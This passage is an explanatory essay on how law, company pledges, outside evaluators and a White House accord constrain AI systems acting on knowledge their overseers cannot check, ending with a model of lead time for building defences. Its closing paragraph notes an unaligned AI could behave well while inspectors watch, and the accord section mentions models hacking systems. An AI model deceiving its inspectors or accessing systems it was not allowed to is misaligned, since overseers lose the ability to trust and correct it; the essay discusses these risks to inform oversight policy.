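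Rules that penalise bad results can increase the pressure to use uncheckable knowledge. If a regulator fines hospitals for every missed tumour, a hospital has good reason to buy the scanner that misses fewest, whether or not anyone can explain its diagnoses. Such fines may be the right policy for tumours, since doctors eventually find out which ones the scanner missed.

### Human oversight in European law

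Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess loan or job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them remember that people tend to trust machines too much.

This gives an overseer the power to reject an action she doesn't understand, but doesn't require her to use it. A loan officer may know how a credit model generally works and where it tends to fail, but still accept a particular score without knowing which pattern produced it.

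Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that recognise faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They can check whether the match is right by comparing the faces, without learning how the model found it.

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Many commercial decisions, such as a wholesaler's choice of supplier, probably fall outside the high-risk category.

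### Anthropic's changed pledge

Developers can also restrict themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

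That is roughly how the leader behaves in the race model, where a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It is also good evidence that competition can weaken a promise that only one company has made, even when that company takes the risks seriously.

Neither version of the policy bans AI systems that act on uncheckable knowledge. The old pledge concerned safeguards against dangers such as theft and misuse, and a model with those safeguards can still act for reasons nobody understands. The new policy relies heavily on published safety plans and risk reports, so it mainly requires disclosure.

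### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that companies may have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

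In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

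Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it claims to. Evaluators like these could enforce a rule on training methods if there were one, but for now they can only report what they find.

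On 15 October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-level access to its models. They received company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

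Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff are not allowed to share details of the models' architecture with METR. Architecture affects how much a model can work out without writing anything down, so an inspector enforcing a rule requiring readable reasoning would need some of those details. Without them, she could still test how well monitors predict the model's behaviour, but those tests wouldn't show what had changed in its design. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the companies' decision to admit evaluators but says they aren't giving the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

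A separate METR study, published in November, shows the same difficulty. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration could show others how to go faster. The race model partly supports his concern. An inspector can avoid the problem by learning a company's secrets and telling its rivals only whether the company has followed the rules, though the rivals then have to trust the inspector.

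### Waiting before building the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast developers can use AI to build more capable AI. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. A government agency could extend the wait.

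Anthropic has started a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. So the company slowed down after dropping its pledge, but it can reverse that at any time.

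A waiting period gives overseers time to study a model before it influences its successor, but the rule wouldn't require them to understand it. If they still can't follow the model's research ideas after 90 days, the company may use those ideas unless the agency intervenes.

Under another of Amodei's principles, the agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. If those improvements had to include overseers' ability to check the model's reasons, the rule would directly limit the use of uncheckable knowledge. Diario TI notes that Amodei didn't propose specific thresholds.

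Mowshowitz supported the testing and auditing requirements but doubted that they would constrain companies. He didn't know how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei himself doesn't think self-regulation is enough, since a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

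Governments have been less willing than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's development. The second part was only an outline for legislation when Amodei published it.

### The White House accord

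On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

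- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess the controls
- appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work and see that the company fixes any problems.

Only the first commitment limits what an AI may do, and it concerns harmful actions, whatever the reasons for them. It would allow a model to find excellent investments through patterns nobody can explain, but not to break into a bank, even if the model explained clearly why it did so.

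The remaining commitments concern supervision and audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. The common standards could include tests of how well an overseer can check a model's reasoning.

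As of early December 2026, none of these rules and agreements prohibits an AI system from acting on knowledge its overseer can't check. They may still slow the spread of such systems, because a company that has to explain a failure to an auditor or a court has some reason to choose an AI whose actions it understands.

### Time to build defences

An agreement could also be temporary. Kosoy hoped for a period in which people would use aligned AI to build defences while nobody deployed a powerful unaligned rival.

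A restricted system would then only need to finish the job in time. Suppose an unrestricted system would take W years to build adequate defences, and a restricted one works at a fraction r of its speed. If its developers have a lead of L years and an agreement holds rivals back for another A years, they succeed when

W/r ≤ L + A.

Suppose W is one year and L is nine months. A restricted system that works half as fast needs two years, so the agreement has to last 15 months. One that works a tenth as fast needs ten years, so the agreement has to last more than nine years. Developers can therefore survive a large alignment tax, but the larger it is, the longer somebody has to keep rivals out.

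Current leads are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He hoped that slowing down could provide an extra year or two to work on alignment. That would be enough for the half-speed system if the slowdown actually provided two years. Christiano warned in 2018 that the first developers of very advanced AI probably wouldn't have much time to spare, because a lot of AI that was almost as good would already exist.

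The defences may depend on uncheckable knowledge too, though some are easy to check. According to Diario TI, Anthropic recently found and corrected more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. An engineer can usually test whether a particular repair works, but not whether any problems remain. A restricted system may also have to ignore a faint pattern in network traffic that would have revealed an intruder. It would be best at defences that people can inspect, such as formally verified software, vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, and attackers would concentrate on whatever these left exposed.

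A temporary ban on powerful rivals should be easier to enforce than a permanent rule about the reasons systems act on. Training a leading model takes large data centres and many specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a pattern inside a network. Amodei wants export controls on chips to keep authoritarian states from catching up while democratic ones slow down.

Inspectors would still have to decide which powerful systems to allow. A developer may wrongly believe that its AI is aligned, and an unaligned AI could behave well while inspectors were watching. If inspectors allowed only systems shown to be aligned, they might have to forbid some safe ones, including systems that could have helped build the defences.
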